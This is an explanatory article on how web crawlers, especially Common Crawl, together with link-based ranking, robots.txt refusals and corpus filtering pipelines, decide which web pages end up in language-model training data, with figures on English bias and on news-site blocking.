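# How Search Engines, Platforms and Web Crawlers Shape AI Training Data

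## From web page to training text: who decides along the way

A language model is a program that learns from a very large set of examples to continue text, one small piece at a time. Those examples make up its pretraining corpus, the text developers first train the model on before they tune its behaviour. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Most of this text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers collect it by automatically fetching pages and following their links to find more.

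The best-documented crawler is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that publishes a new, free archive of web pages roughly every month. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search engines had, rather than to supply AI developers. Baack (2024) interviewed the staff for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, and found that language model developers came to outnumber Common Crawl's other users only after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. The staff deliberately leave hate speech in the archive for people who study it. Developers therefore make or borrow a derived corpus, a cleaned and filtered version such as C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, instead of training on the raw archive.

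### The path of a single page

If a retired piano tuner writes a web page on replacing a broken hammer, several things have to happen before a model learns from it. Someone other than the model's developer has a say in nearly all of them.

The tuner has to write the page and keep it online. Search engines already influence this step, since a writer who expects no visitors from search may not bother, or may post the advice on a platform where a moderator can delete it. Then somebody has to link to the page. Crawlers find pages by following links, so the owners of other piano sites unknowingly help decide whether this one is found.

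The next step is discovery. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack. It adds addresses from earlier crawls, small scouting crawls and sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish. If the only link to the tuner's page is in a Facebook post, CCBot will not find the page, because Facebook blocks CCBot.

Common Crawl may know a page's address and still not fetch the page. In any month it visits only a fraction of the addresses it knows, and it favours sites with high harmonic centrality, a score that adds up the inverse link distances from all other sites. The tuner's web host may also refuse Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt, a file that lists what named crawlers may fetch. Crawlers obey this file voluntarily. The content delivery network that serves the site may also stop CCBot with a bot manager, a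 service that identifies automated visitors and blocks or admits them.

A fetched page is mostly code, and extraction software has to find the writing. In Common Crawl's archive for November 2026, the compressed page captures take up 87.78 tebibytes, and the plain text extracted from them takes up 6.03 tebibytes. Whoever writes the extraction tool decides what counts as text and what as a menu. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, redid the extraction for its own corpus because Common Crawl's text files contained too many menu items.

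Developers then apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that keep or drop documents according to a chosen notion of good text. A classifier learns that notion from a reference corpus, a sample of supposedly good writing that often comes from people outside the company. Developers also borrow blocklists and drop pages that match a listed word or domain.

After that the developer removes duplicates, and the result depends on who has copied whom. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI keeps the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-identical ones, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). If another site copied the tuner's advice last year, the developer may keep the copy and discard the original.

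Finally, the developer samples the text, using some kinds several times in training and others only in part. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted results on a set of test tasks. The people who wrote those tests, many of them at other institutions, therefore indirectly influenced how much text about piano repair went into training.

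### Third-party filters and inherited curation

A third-party filter is any rule, score or refusal from someone other than the model developer that affects which text can enter a corpus. Inherited curation is the combined selection that results from these filters, whether they apply before the developer's own pipeline begins or inside it.

The filters work either directly or indirectly, and each way calls for different evidence. In direct use, a developer applies an outside judgement, such as a list or a score, to the data. For example, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets, which trade officials drew up for trade policy, as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. With indirect influence, no one applies a judgement to the data, and text is missing because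 no one linked to it, no crawler fetched it or no one wrote it.

Researchers can trace direct use through code and documentation, and they can rerun the filter to see what it removes. Indirect influence is harder to measure because they have to guess what the data would otherwise have contained. The same judgement can affect the data both ways. A robots.txt refusal has an indirect influence when it keeps a page out of a crawl, but OpenAI also uses refusals directly by looking for those addressed to its own crawler, GPTBot, when it processes public datasets collected by other organisations.

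### A page's chance of entering a corpus

The stages collapse into a short formula:

P(in corpus) = P(selected for crawling) × P(accessible, if selected) × P(kept, if fetched)

Selection covers linking, discovery and the crawler's ranking, accessibility covers refusals and blocks, and keeping covers everything from extraction to sampling. Each chance applies only to pages that passed the previous step, so the chances can be multiplied even when the steps favour the same pages. The formula starts from existing pages, so it doesn't account for material that was never written.

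Small differences in the chance of being kept compound from one step to the next. In an invented example, two groups of pages are equally common on the web, and group A is never more than twice as likely as group B to pass a step.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on the web | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Selected for crawling | 50% | 25% |
| Accessible, if selected | 90% | 60% |
| Kept, if fetched | 10% | 5% |
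| Pages in the corpus | 45,000 | 7,500 |

Group A ends up with six times as many pages. If the developer notices that its filter keeps group B pages at half the rate of group A pages and corrects this, group B rises to 15,000 pages, but the ratio is still three to one. To reach parity, the developer would have to keep 30% of the group B pages it received, three times the rate for group A, and so accept pages it would otherwise have rejected. This is impossible where the crawler fetched nothing, because no later filter can recover a page that was never fetched. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) make this point about their employer, Common Crawl, in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*.

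Evidence suggests that crawlers do not favour the pages that developers' quality filters would keep. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared how thoroughly Common Crawl covered websites with the density of high-quality pages on them, as judged by a quality filter. Across six crawls from 2021 to 2024, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, lay between −0.057 and −0.151, meaning that sites with a higher density of such pages tended to be covered slightly less thoroughly. Other quality classifiers gave similar results. A single crawl missed roughly 58 million pages that the filter would have rated highly, or about 58 billion tokens. Later crawls may have picked up some of these pages, but the study did not measure the overlap.

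Putting real numbers into the formula is harder, especially for selection. Nobody has a list of all web pages from which to calculate a percentage. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats Common Crawl as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it cannot show what Common Crawl leaves out. Common Crawl's chief crawl engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" next to the number of addresses he knows to exist. Researchers can compare one group of sites with another, but they cannot say what share of the whole web either group has lost.

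### How much text, and how much survives

Common Crawl's archive for November 2026 holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). CCBot gathered these pages, which total 382.14 tebibytes uncompressed, in two weeks. It had not visited about 768 million of the addresses, or 35%, before. Common Crawl's whole collection holds more than 300 billion captures, many of them repeat visits to the same page. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts the text of all crawls before 2023 at 240 trillion tokens, many times what a typical model trains on.

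Most of this never reaches a model. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, note that open pipelines often discard over 90% of what a crawler collected. *Olmo 3* gives the count at each step for web text collected up to the end of 2024:

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Captured by Common Crawl | 252.6 |
| After blocklist, length, symbol, repetition and language filters | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
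| After removal of near copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

Only about 1.2% of the captured documents remain at the end. Many of the others are not in English, and some are repeat captures of a page that stayed in, so a page's removal does not mean that somebody judged it to be bad. For an English-only corpus, the decision about language removes far more text than the rules about quality. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another open pipeline, reports that in a sample of one 2025 crawl, language identification removed 81% of all tokens and a standard set of text-quality rules removed 1.4%.

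How much filtering a model needs is unsettled. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better when trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on any of five filtered subsets, provided they passed over the data enough times. The sample was only 670 million tokens, so the result may not carry over to full-sized training. It still bears on the formula, because a developer can raise the share of pages it keeps at any time, but has to crawl again to change what the crawler selected.

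Many developers start from the same archive, Common Crawl. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that 30 (64%) used at least one filtered version of it. The true number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little for him to tell. Most developers who used Common Crawl took a version that someone else had filtered and published, with C4 and EleutherAI's Pile-CC the most popular. The BigScience workshop, an international project to build an open model, included Common Crawl because leaving it out would have made comparison with earlier models difficult.

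Some accounts of GPT-3, the most cited example, put its reliance on Common Crawl at over 80%, while others put it at 60%. Both figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced the model. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion available tokens, or 82%, but OpenAI drew only 60% of the training examples from it, giving more weight to sources it considered better. Over the whole of training, OpenAI used the average Common Crawl token 0.44 times and the average Wikipedia token 3.4 times. The 60% figure therefore better describes what the model was trained on. Olmo 3 had a similar gap five years later, with Common Crawl making up 87% of the available tokens and 76% of the final mix.

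### What the leading companies disclose

According to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, the largest companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI) run their own crawlers and do not depend on Common Crawl alone, while almost everyone else who discloses anything about their training data appears to use Common Crawl. Anthropic also has a crawler, ClaudeBot, which its *model training notice* says obeys robots.txt and stays away from password-protected pages. Google says in its training summary for the Gemma 4 model that its crawlers also gather material for its search indexes.

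These companies still use Common Crawl. OpenAI lists it as a source for GPT-6 Astra, whose training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists it for Claude Opus 5. Neither company says what share of the training text comes from Common Crawl.

European law now requires these summaries. Companies are supposed to use the template to list the names of their crawlers and the top 10% of all domains scraped, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but most have not supplied the domains. OpenAI, for example, describes its sources by type, such as "region-specific portals". The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries by early August 2026. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most cited Common Crawl without stating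 which crawls they had used, so outsiders cannot look up which pages were included. In its running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab gives the open Swiss model Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+.

Most of the evidence about how outside parties shape training text therefore comes from open corpora, whose makers publish their filters and often the data. This evidence applies to closed models to the extent that they use the same archive and tools. Only the owner of a private crawler can check how far it follows the same choices as Common Crawl.

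## How Common Crawl chooses which pages to fetch

Common Crawl has explained its choices in slides, mailing-list posts and monthly statistics, so outsiders can understand most of them. The pages in an average crawl contain more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a lecture by the engineer who runs the crawler. A crawl fetches only two or three billion pages, so it leaves out roughly nine in ten of the addresses it could try.

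### From known addresses to a fetch list

Common Crawl chooses pages from CrawlDB, its database of known addresses, which stores a score for each address and the date of the last attempt to fetch it. As of early 2023, Common Crawl updated the database before each crawl by adding about 4 billion links from the previous crawl, 4 billion addresses from site owners' sitemaps and 1.5 billion links from a one-day scouting crawl. The scouting crawl starts from the home pages of about 40 million sites.

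Common Crawl also deletes addresses that have not turned up for a long time as links or in lists from outside. Nagel explained why in a mailing-list thread, *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (Portabella, 2016), two years after it began. The database, CrawlDB, had reached 17.5 billion entries and become too slow to update. If the only site that links to the piano tuner's page closes down, Common Crawl may eventually delete the page's address even though the page is still online.

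Common Crawl uses each domain's harmonic centrality score to score the domain's pages. It does this either by counting the links to each page or by using OPIC, a method that passes scores from page to page along links. It then raises the scores of pages that are new or that it has not visited for a while, and lowers the scores of pages it fetched recently.

Common Crawl has a monthly quota, so the minimum score a page needs depends on how many other pages are candidates. The organisation's director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

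Even with the bonus for new pages, much of each crawl consists of repeat visits. Staff told Baack in 2023 that the crawler had visited about half of each month's addresses in earlier crawls. In June 2026 the share was about 77%, based on the count of new addresses in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

The fetch list that Nagel describes held 4 billion addresses from 45 million domains. After two weeks the crawler had fetched 3 billion pages from 35 million domains. Some of the remaining pages no longer existed, and some sites blocked the crawler in robots.txt. Other fetches failed because of network trouble or because one of Common Crawl's cheap rented machines shut down.

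### How harmonic centrality works

A site has a high harmonic centrality if many other sites can reach it by following few links. The formula is:

H(v) = the sum, over all other sites u, of 1/d(u,v)

Here d(u,v) is the smallest number of links needed to get from site u to site v. A site one link away from v adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to v adds nothing. Common Crawl's statistics page writes the distance as d(v,u), but the score uses links leading to the site.

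In an example with five sites and four links, A and C link to B, D links to C, and E links to D.

| Site | Sites that can reach it (distance) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | A (1), C (1), D (2), E (3) | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83 |
| C | D (1), E (2) | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 |
| D | E (1) | 1 |
| A | none | 0 |
| E | none | 0 |

A site's outgoing links do nothing for its own score. A links to the most central site of the five and still scores 0.

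PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, works differently. Each site divides its own score equally among the sites it links to:

PR(v) = the sum, over all sites u that link to v, of PR(u)/L(u)

L(u) is the number of links from site u. Harmonic centrality and PageRank can rank the same site very differently. In an example from Nagel's lecture, Stanford University's domain ranks 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, and Brigham Young University's ranks 394th and 2,736th.

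Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because it is harder to manipulate with link farms, groups of sites that exist only to promote another site by linking to it. Suppose a spammer registers 1,000 domains that no one else links to and links them all to a shop. Each domain is one link away from the shop and adds 1 to its score, so the whole farm adds 1,000.

If one central site links to the shop instead, and 50 million sites can reach that central site in three steps, they can all reach the shop in four. The link therefore adds 50 million × 1/4, or 12.5 million, to the shop's score. The spammer would need 12.5 million isolated domains to match it. Subdomains would not help, because Common Crawl counts a domain and all its subdomains as one site when it calculates domain scores.

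PageRank is easier to manipulate in this way because its standard version gives every site a small minimum score. Each of the spammer's domains can pass most of that score to the shop. With the usual settings, 1,000 of these domains would raise the shop's PageRank to more than 100 times the average. With harmonic centrality, the shop would still score far below any site with one link from the well-connected part of the web.

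However, harmonic centrality makes a link from a central site very valuable, no matter how many other sites that site links to, so site owners who want their pages in the archive have a reason to seek such links. Common Crawl also counts technical links, such as those to web fonts and scripts, so a site can become central because web designers use its files, not because they recommend it.

Common Crawl calculates the scores from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three. For June to August 2026, it found 119.7 million domains with 2.5 billion links between them. A link counts only if the crawler fetched the page that contains it. If a piano makers' association blocks the crawler, the links on its site no longer count, and the workshops it lists may rank lower even if their own sites haven't changed. Search engines also have some influence on the scores, since people tend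 to link to pages they can find.

### Keeping the crawler out of junk

Common Crawl does not systematically remove spam, but its staff watch the crawl for large networks of junk domains, which can trap the crawler. The director told Baack that without checks, most of a crawl could consist of "junk pages trying to sell you blenders". Staff intervene manually because software does not detect these networks reliably.

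In October 2017 the crawler ran into a network of this kind and fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains. Links on these pages pointed to 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl has since limited the number of subdomains it visits per domain, and it blocks the worst networks.

To find them, Nagel looks for low-ranking domains with unusually many subdomains or outgoing links. One test multiplies a domain's rank by its number of subdomains. The domain 6suqmv2.site ranked about 34 millionth and had nearly a million subdomains. Blogspot had over five million but ranked 24th, so its result was about 270,000 times smaller. Nagel can find the rest of a network from a few suspicious domains because the network's members link heavily to one another.

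Rank therefore affects both how much of a domain the crawler fetches and whether the domain looks like spam. For example, a new blog host that gives each writer a subdomain could look like spam until enough sites link to it.

### How much of each site the crawler takes

A domain's rank also determines how many of its pages a crawl may include. Nagel gives these limits for 2022:

| Limit | Top domains | New domains and those ranked below 64 million |
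|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

A host is one full site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and a domain can have many hosts. Limits for domains in the middle of the ranking fall between these two extremes on a logarithmic scale.

These limits don't affect a piano tuner's 40-page website, but a single crawl could include at most 1% of a local history archive with 100,000 pages and hardly any incoming links. Coverage of the largest sites is also incomplete. English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles on one host, so a crawl could include only about 2% of them. Even without the limit, the crawler could fetch no more than about 242,000 pages from one host in two weeks, because it waits at least five seconds between requests.

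When Common Crawl still used PageRank, Martin Hepp, who works on structured product data, argued that it missed pages deep inside large sites, such as those for individual products (Hepp, 2012). He thought this might be acceptable for training machine-learning systems. For language models, that depends on what they are supposed to learn, because a model can pick up grammar from almost any page but a part number only from a page that contains it.

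Common Crawl also cuts off pages that exceed a size limit, which was one mebibyte until March 2025 and has been five mebibytes since. The crawl collects mostly HTML pages and rarely includes PDFs, so reports and scientific papers are underrepresented.

### When a search engine supplied the addresses

Common Crawl has relied on harmonic centrality only since 2017. It used PageRank from 2008 to 2012, and from 2013 to 2016 it mainly fetched addresses from a list that a search engine had donated.

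The search engine was blekko, which was founded in 2007 and employed human editors to help keep spam out of its results. In December 2012 Common Crawl (2012) announced that blekko was donating its ranking data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. The data contained a rank for each domain and each address, and marked those that blekko considered spam or pornography. Common Crawl planned to use the data to avoid both and to reduce the influence of excessive search engine optimisation.

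Common Crawl turned the donated list into its address database. The crawler fetched the pages at those addresses without following links, so a page missing from the list could not enter the archive, no matter how many sites linked to it. The list for the spring 2014 crawl contained about 6 billion addresses.

Meusel (2015), in *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls*, asked why Common Crawl's announcements no longer mentioned blekko. Stephen Merity of Common Crawl replied that IBM had bought blekko and that blekko could no longer supply rankings, so the crawler was still working mostly from old addresses from blekko. Another user, Christian Buck, wrote that these crawls seemed "strongly biased towards the English part of the web" compared with the 2012 crawl.

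The following year, David Portabella noticed that Common Crawl had a company's home page but not the "Mission and Values" page it linked to. Nagel told him that the page's address was probably missing from the database. The database then held more than 7 billion addresses, mostly from blekko and the search marketing company Moz.

Because it worked from an ageing list, Common Crawl also fetched many of the same pages again. Of all the addresses fetched in July and August 2016, 65% appeared in both months. In an undated post, Sebastian Nagel described the rankings at the time as a mixture from earlier donations, with no score for many addresses. In April 2017, he wrote in *List of root domains?*, a thread started by Aleks B (2017), that older pages still had blekko's rankings while newer ones had scores based on harmonic centrality.

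In May 2017 Common Crawl (2017) published its first web graph, partly to find more hosts to crawl. The graph contained 385 million hosts. The crawler had visited 17% of them in the previous three months, and the others appeared only in links.

Blekko's judgement indirectly influenced language models. OpenAI did not apply blekko's list to its data, but it took GPT-3's Common Crawl text from crawls of 2016 to 2019, and in 2016 most of the addresses still came from blekko. Most developers use crawls from 2017 or later, according to Baack. The donated lists still affected these crawls, because Common Crawl calculated its first centrality scores from pages that the lists had helped to select. The effect has probably faded as Common Crawl has added billions of addresses from links and sitemaps to its database.

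### A stable core of domains

If Common Crawl favours the same well-linked sites each month, those sites should keep appearing in its archives. Paris and colleagues used 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 to test how stable the selection is.

Paris and colleagues treat the domains available to the crawler as balls in an urn. In each round the crawler draws a share c of them. A share α then survives to the next round, and new domains replace the others. They estimate c and α from containment and the discovery curve. Containment is the share of domains in one crawl that appear again in a later one. The discovery curve shows how many different domains a series of crawls has found so far.

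The two measures give different values of c and α because domains do not all behave alike. Containment gives a higher survival rate because it mainly reflects sites that keep reappearing, while new sites have more effect on the discovery curve.

Paris and colleagues therefore divide the domains into a core and a shell. In their model, core domains never disappear and the crawler fetches them every time, while shell domains come and go. The expected containment after t rounds is:

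g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

The core's share of all domains is κ, and c and α now describe only the shell. As t increases, the shell's part of the formula shrinks towards zero, leaving only the core. κ is about 0.4 by both measures.

The true share may be slightly lower. The formula sets the level at which containment settles equal to κ, but by the study's definitions that level should be the core's share of a single crawl. That share is larger than κ because the crawler fetches all of the core and only part of the shell. With the reported coverage of about 0.78, correcting this would lower the containment-based estimate to about 0.34. The discovery curve does not have this problem, and the evidence for a large, stable core remains.

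One would expect a stable core if Common Crawl favoured well-linked sites, but a stable core does not prove that the selection is biased. Paris and colleagues do not report which domains are in the core, what languages they use or how many links they have. The size of the core also depends on how long websites last. A university's domain may appear in every crawl because many sites link to it, or because universities rarely close. The model covers only domains within the crawler's reach, so it cannot show what Common Crawl misses altogether.

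The same model gave a core of only 0.06 for the German Academic Web, an archive that starts from a fixed list of university home pages and does not rank by centrality. This difference does not show that Common Crawl is more repetitive, because the German figure is for individual pages, which disappear much faster than domains, and the archive's crawls were six months apart.

Developers who combine many crawls collect the same core sites repeatedly. They also collect shell sites that a single crawl would have missed, so using more crawls can still broaden a corpus after they remove the duplicates.

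### Why so much of the crawl is in English

English pages made up 44.0% of Common Crawl in 2018 and 46.6% in 2022, according to Nagel's lecture. Over the same period, Russian fell from 9.3% to 5.9%. No language he lists other than English reached 6% in 2022.

Nagel gives several reasons why English may be overrepresented. The crawler requests content in English, so a site with several language versions may return the English one. It runs from a data centre in Virginia, and some sites choose the language based on the visitor's location. The crawler can also fetch more from nearby servers because they respond faster. Pages took an average of 0.9 seconds to fetch from Canadian domains and nearly 2 seconds from Vietnamese ones.

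Only multilingual sites can switch to English for the crawler. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates that 15% of all websites are multilingual, compared with 33.7% of the million most visited. If popular sites also tend to have many links pointing to them, Common Crawl's ranking favours sites that are more likely to switch to English. A Dutch museum's website with an English version could then be well represented in the crawl while much of its Dutch text is missing.

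Nobody can say exactly how much English the crawl should contain. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. This is slightly more than English's share of Common Crawl's pages in 2022, so that share alone does not show that the crawler favours English. However, W3Techs counts sites rather than pages, and its figures do not show which version of a multilingual site the crawler received.

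Smaller languages barely appear in Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. Some of these languages have few speakers or few websites, so the count doesn't show how much the crawler's choices contribute. Common Crawl regards coverage as a problem and reports work on overlooked languages in a quarterly update, *Common Crawl Foundation* (Skrenta, 2026). It also says there that its archive should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture".

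### Do central sites make better training text?

Favouring central sites would do developers little harm if those sites also had the most useful text. In *Hubs or Fringes?*, Badoni, Chen and Wang tested whether they do by training models on text from more and less central parts of Common Crawl. They call their method WebGraphMix.

One study took a filtered and deduplicated corpus and matched each document to its host in a Common Crawl web graph with 13.9 million hosts. It scored the hosts by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others, and by Katz centrality, which counts all the routes that lead to a host and gives longer ones less weight. For each selection of documents, the study trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens and tested it on 23 tasks.

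| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 |
| Most central hosts, betweenness | 39.4 |
| Most central hosts, Katz | 39.2 |
| Most central hosts, a measure similar to PageRank | 39.6 |
| Least central hosts, betweenness | 40.0 |
| Least central hosts, Katz | 40.5 |
| Half most central, half least central, betweenness | 41.4 |
| Half most central, half least central, Katz | 40.8 |
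| Best documents by a quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Half and half by betweenness, combined with the classifier | 43.8 |

Text from central hosts alone did slightly worse than a random sample on all three measures. When hosts were ranked by Katz centrality, text from central hosts helped most with symbolic reasoning, raising scores by 1.4 points, but it lowered reading comprehension scores by 2.4 points. Text from the least central hosts raised scores for science and factual knowledge by just over a point. Badoni and colleagues conclude that models learn different things from the two groups and benefit from both.

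The half-and-half mixture of central and peripheral hosts scored 1.6 points higher than a random sample, but the evidence for mixing is weaker than that gain makes it look. A random sample already includes both kinds of host, so the gain must come from using less of the text in between. With Katz centrality, the score was 40.5 with no central text, 39.5 with a quarter and 40.8 with half, so differences of about a point may be partly chance. With a smaller model of 412 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points.

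Combining centrality with the quality classifier gave steadier results, and every combination tested did better than the classifier alone. A site's position in the web graph therefore seems to contain useful information that the classifier misses, but choosing only the most central sites is a poor way to use it. This fits the earlier finding that Common Crawl covers sites with a high density of good pages no more thoroughly than others. It also gives some support to proposals such as Craw4LLM, which would rank pages for crawling by their likely value as training text instead of by their links.

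The experiment did not test harmonic centrality itself, and all its documents came from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so even its least central hosts had ranked high enough to enter the archive. Testing the text that Common Crawl's ranking leaves out would require crawling the omitted pages separately.

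## Sites and network companies that turn crawlers away

After a crawler picks a page to fetch, the site can still refuse it, either through a request in robots.txt or a block by a bot manager. Site owners normally control their own robots.txt, but a hosting or network company often runs the bot manager and can apply one rule to thousands of sites whose owners have never thought about AI training.

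### How a crawler reads robots.txt

A robots.txt file contains groups of rules. Each group names one or more crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may or may not fetch. A group marked with an asterisk applies to every crawler without a group of its own. Under the current standard, RFC 9309, a crawler follows the group that best matches its name. If several rules in that group match a page's address, the crawler follows the longest one, and if an allow rule and a disallow rule are equally long, it follows the allow rule.

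Suppose the piano tuner's site has these rules:

| Crawler | Rules |
|---|---|
| * | Disallow: / |
| Googlebot | Disallow: /drafts/ |
| GPTBot | Disallow: / and Allow: /guides/ |

The single slash stands for the whole site. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, may fetch the page /guides/hammer because its own group excludes only drafts. OpenAI's GPTBot may fetch it too, because "/guides/" is a longer match than "/". Common Crawl's CCBot may not, because the tuner's file doesn't name it and it therefore falls under the asterisk.

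If a site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch everything. The standard treats a "forbidden" response the same way, so if a firewall stops a crawler from reading the file, the standard permits that crawler to fetch the whole site. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler should stay away from the whole site. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and lists the names that AI companies use for different purposes. OpenAI, for example, has GPTBot for training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks about. Google-Extended is only a name for use in robots.txt. Blocking it restricts some AI uses of a site's pages, but Googlebot still fetches them.

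Robots.txt restrictions work only if crawlers comply. RFC 9309, which defines the protocol, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites studies by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Other crawlers are less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that compliance varied between types of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter.

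A company that obeys a site's block on its crawler may still end up with the site's text. If the site blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, its text can appear in users' conversations, and a company that trains on those conversations could include the site's text in its training data.

Many site owners state their wishes about crawling only in their terms of service, which crawlers do not read. Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt restricted about 5% of the C4 corpus, and that the share rose to 45% when they included terms of service.

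### Which sites refuse

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million websites most visited in Google's Chrome browser, which account for 95% of Chrome page loads. About 56% of the sites had a robots.txt file, and nearly two-thirds of those files had only general rules for all crawlers.

| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Sites refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training data | 10.6% |
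| CCBot | Common Crawl's archive | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training data | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google's AI training | 8.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | Pages requested by ChatGPT users | 6.5% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity's AI search | 6.0% |
| Googlebot | Google Search | 4.0% |

Robots.txt files in Common Crawl's archives show that the share of pages on sites that refuse GPTBot began to rise after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that the crawler would obey robots.txt. The share on sites that refuse Googlebot stayed level from 2023 to 2025.

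Popular sites refuse crawlers more often. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% refused GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The rate also varied by type of site. It was more than 14% for news and entertainment sites, 9.0% for education sites and 4.0% for shopping sites.

Companies that want customers to find them have little reason to refuse crawlers. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 business software and financial technology companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. Only 18 sites (3.2%) refused any training crawler, and three (0.5%) refused an AI search crawler. GPTBot's name appeared in 98 files, but only 11 sites refused it access to any of the six pages tested.

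Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, and their sample covers only young, venture-backed firms. Their result still agrees with the low blocking rate for shopping sites. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can collect nearly all the marketing text on such sites but misses much of the text on news sites.

### The gap between news outlets

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and factual reporting. Overall, 34.2% of the outlets refused GPTBot, but the rate differed greatly between groups.

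| Rating | Outlets refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

If GPTBot obeys robots.txt files, it can read about 96% of right-leaning outlets but only 42% of neutral ones. The gap in access is just as wide between outlets that differ in how factual their reporting is.

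These figures do not show that an outlet's politics or accuracy leads it to refuse crawlers, because the study does not separate the two ratings from each other or from an outlet's size and business model. A newspaper with subscribers and lawyers has more reason to refuse than a small site whose owner wants its articles to spread, whatever their politics. The ratings are also one organisation's judgement.

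A second measure of political leaning, unlike the first, shows almost no difference between sites with strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning audiences. It scores about 15,200 websites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, using accounts that researchers had matched to US voter records. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one.

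The large difference between left and right therefore disappears on this measure, but both still differ from the centre. This remaining difference is recent. In September 2022, before the rush to block AI crawlers, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with partisan audiences refused CCBot.

### What changed in FineWeb

To see whether refusals had affected training text, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's first release of text from 2020 with a release from 2025. Each contained more than 170 billion tokens. The share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, or from about 780 million to 440 million per 170 billion tokens.

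The paper also reports that the share of text from strongly partisan sites grew. It gives several figures for this growth, which all show an increase but do not match, and it is not always clear what total they are shares of. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the rise in partisan text "without inferring causation". Partisan sites may have published more between 2020 and 2025, or gained more links, and either could have brought more of their pages into Common Crawl. A stronger test would compare outlets that began to refuse crawlers with similar outlets that did not, over time.

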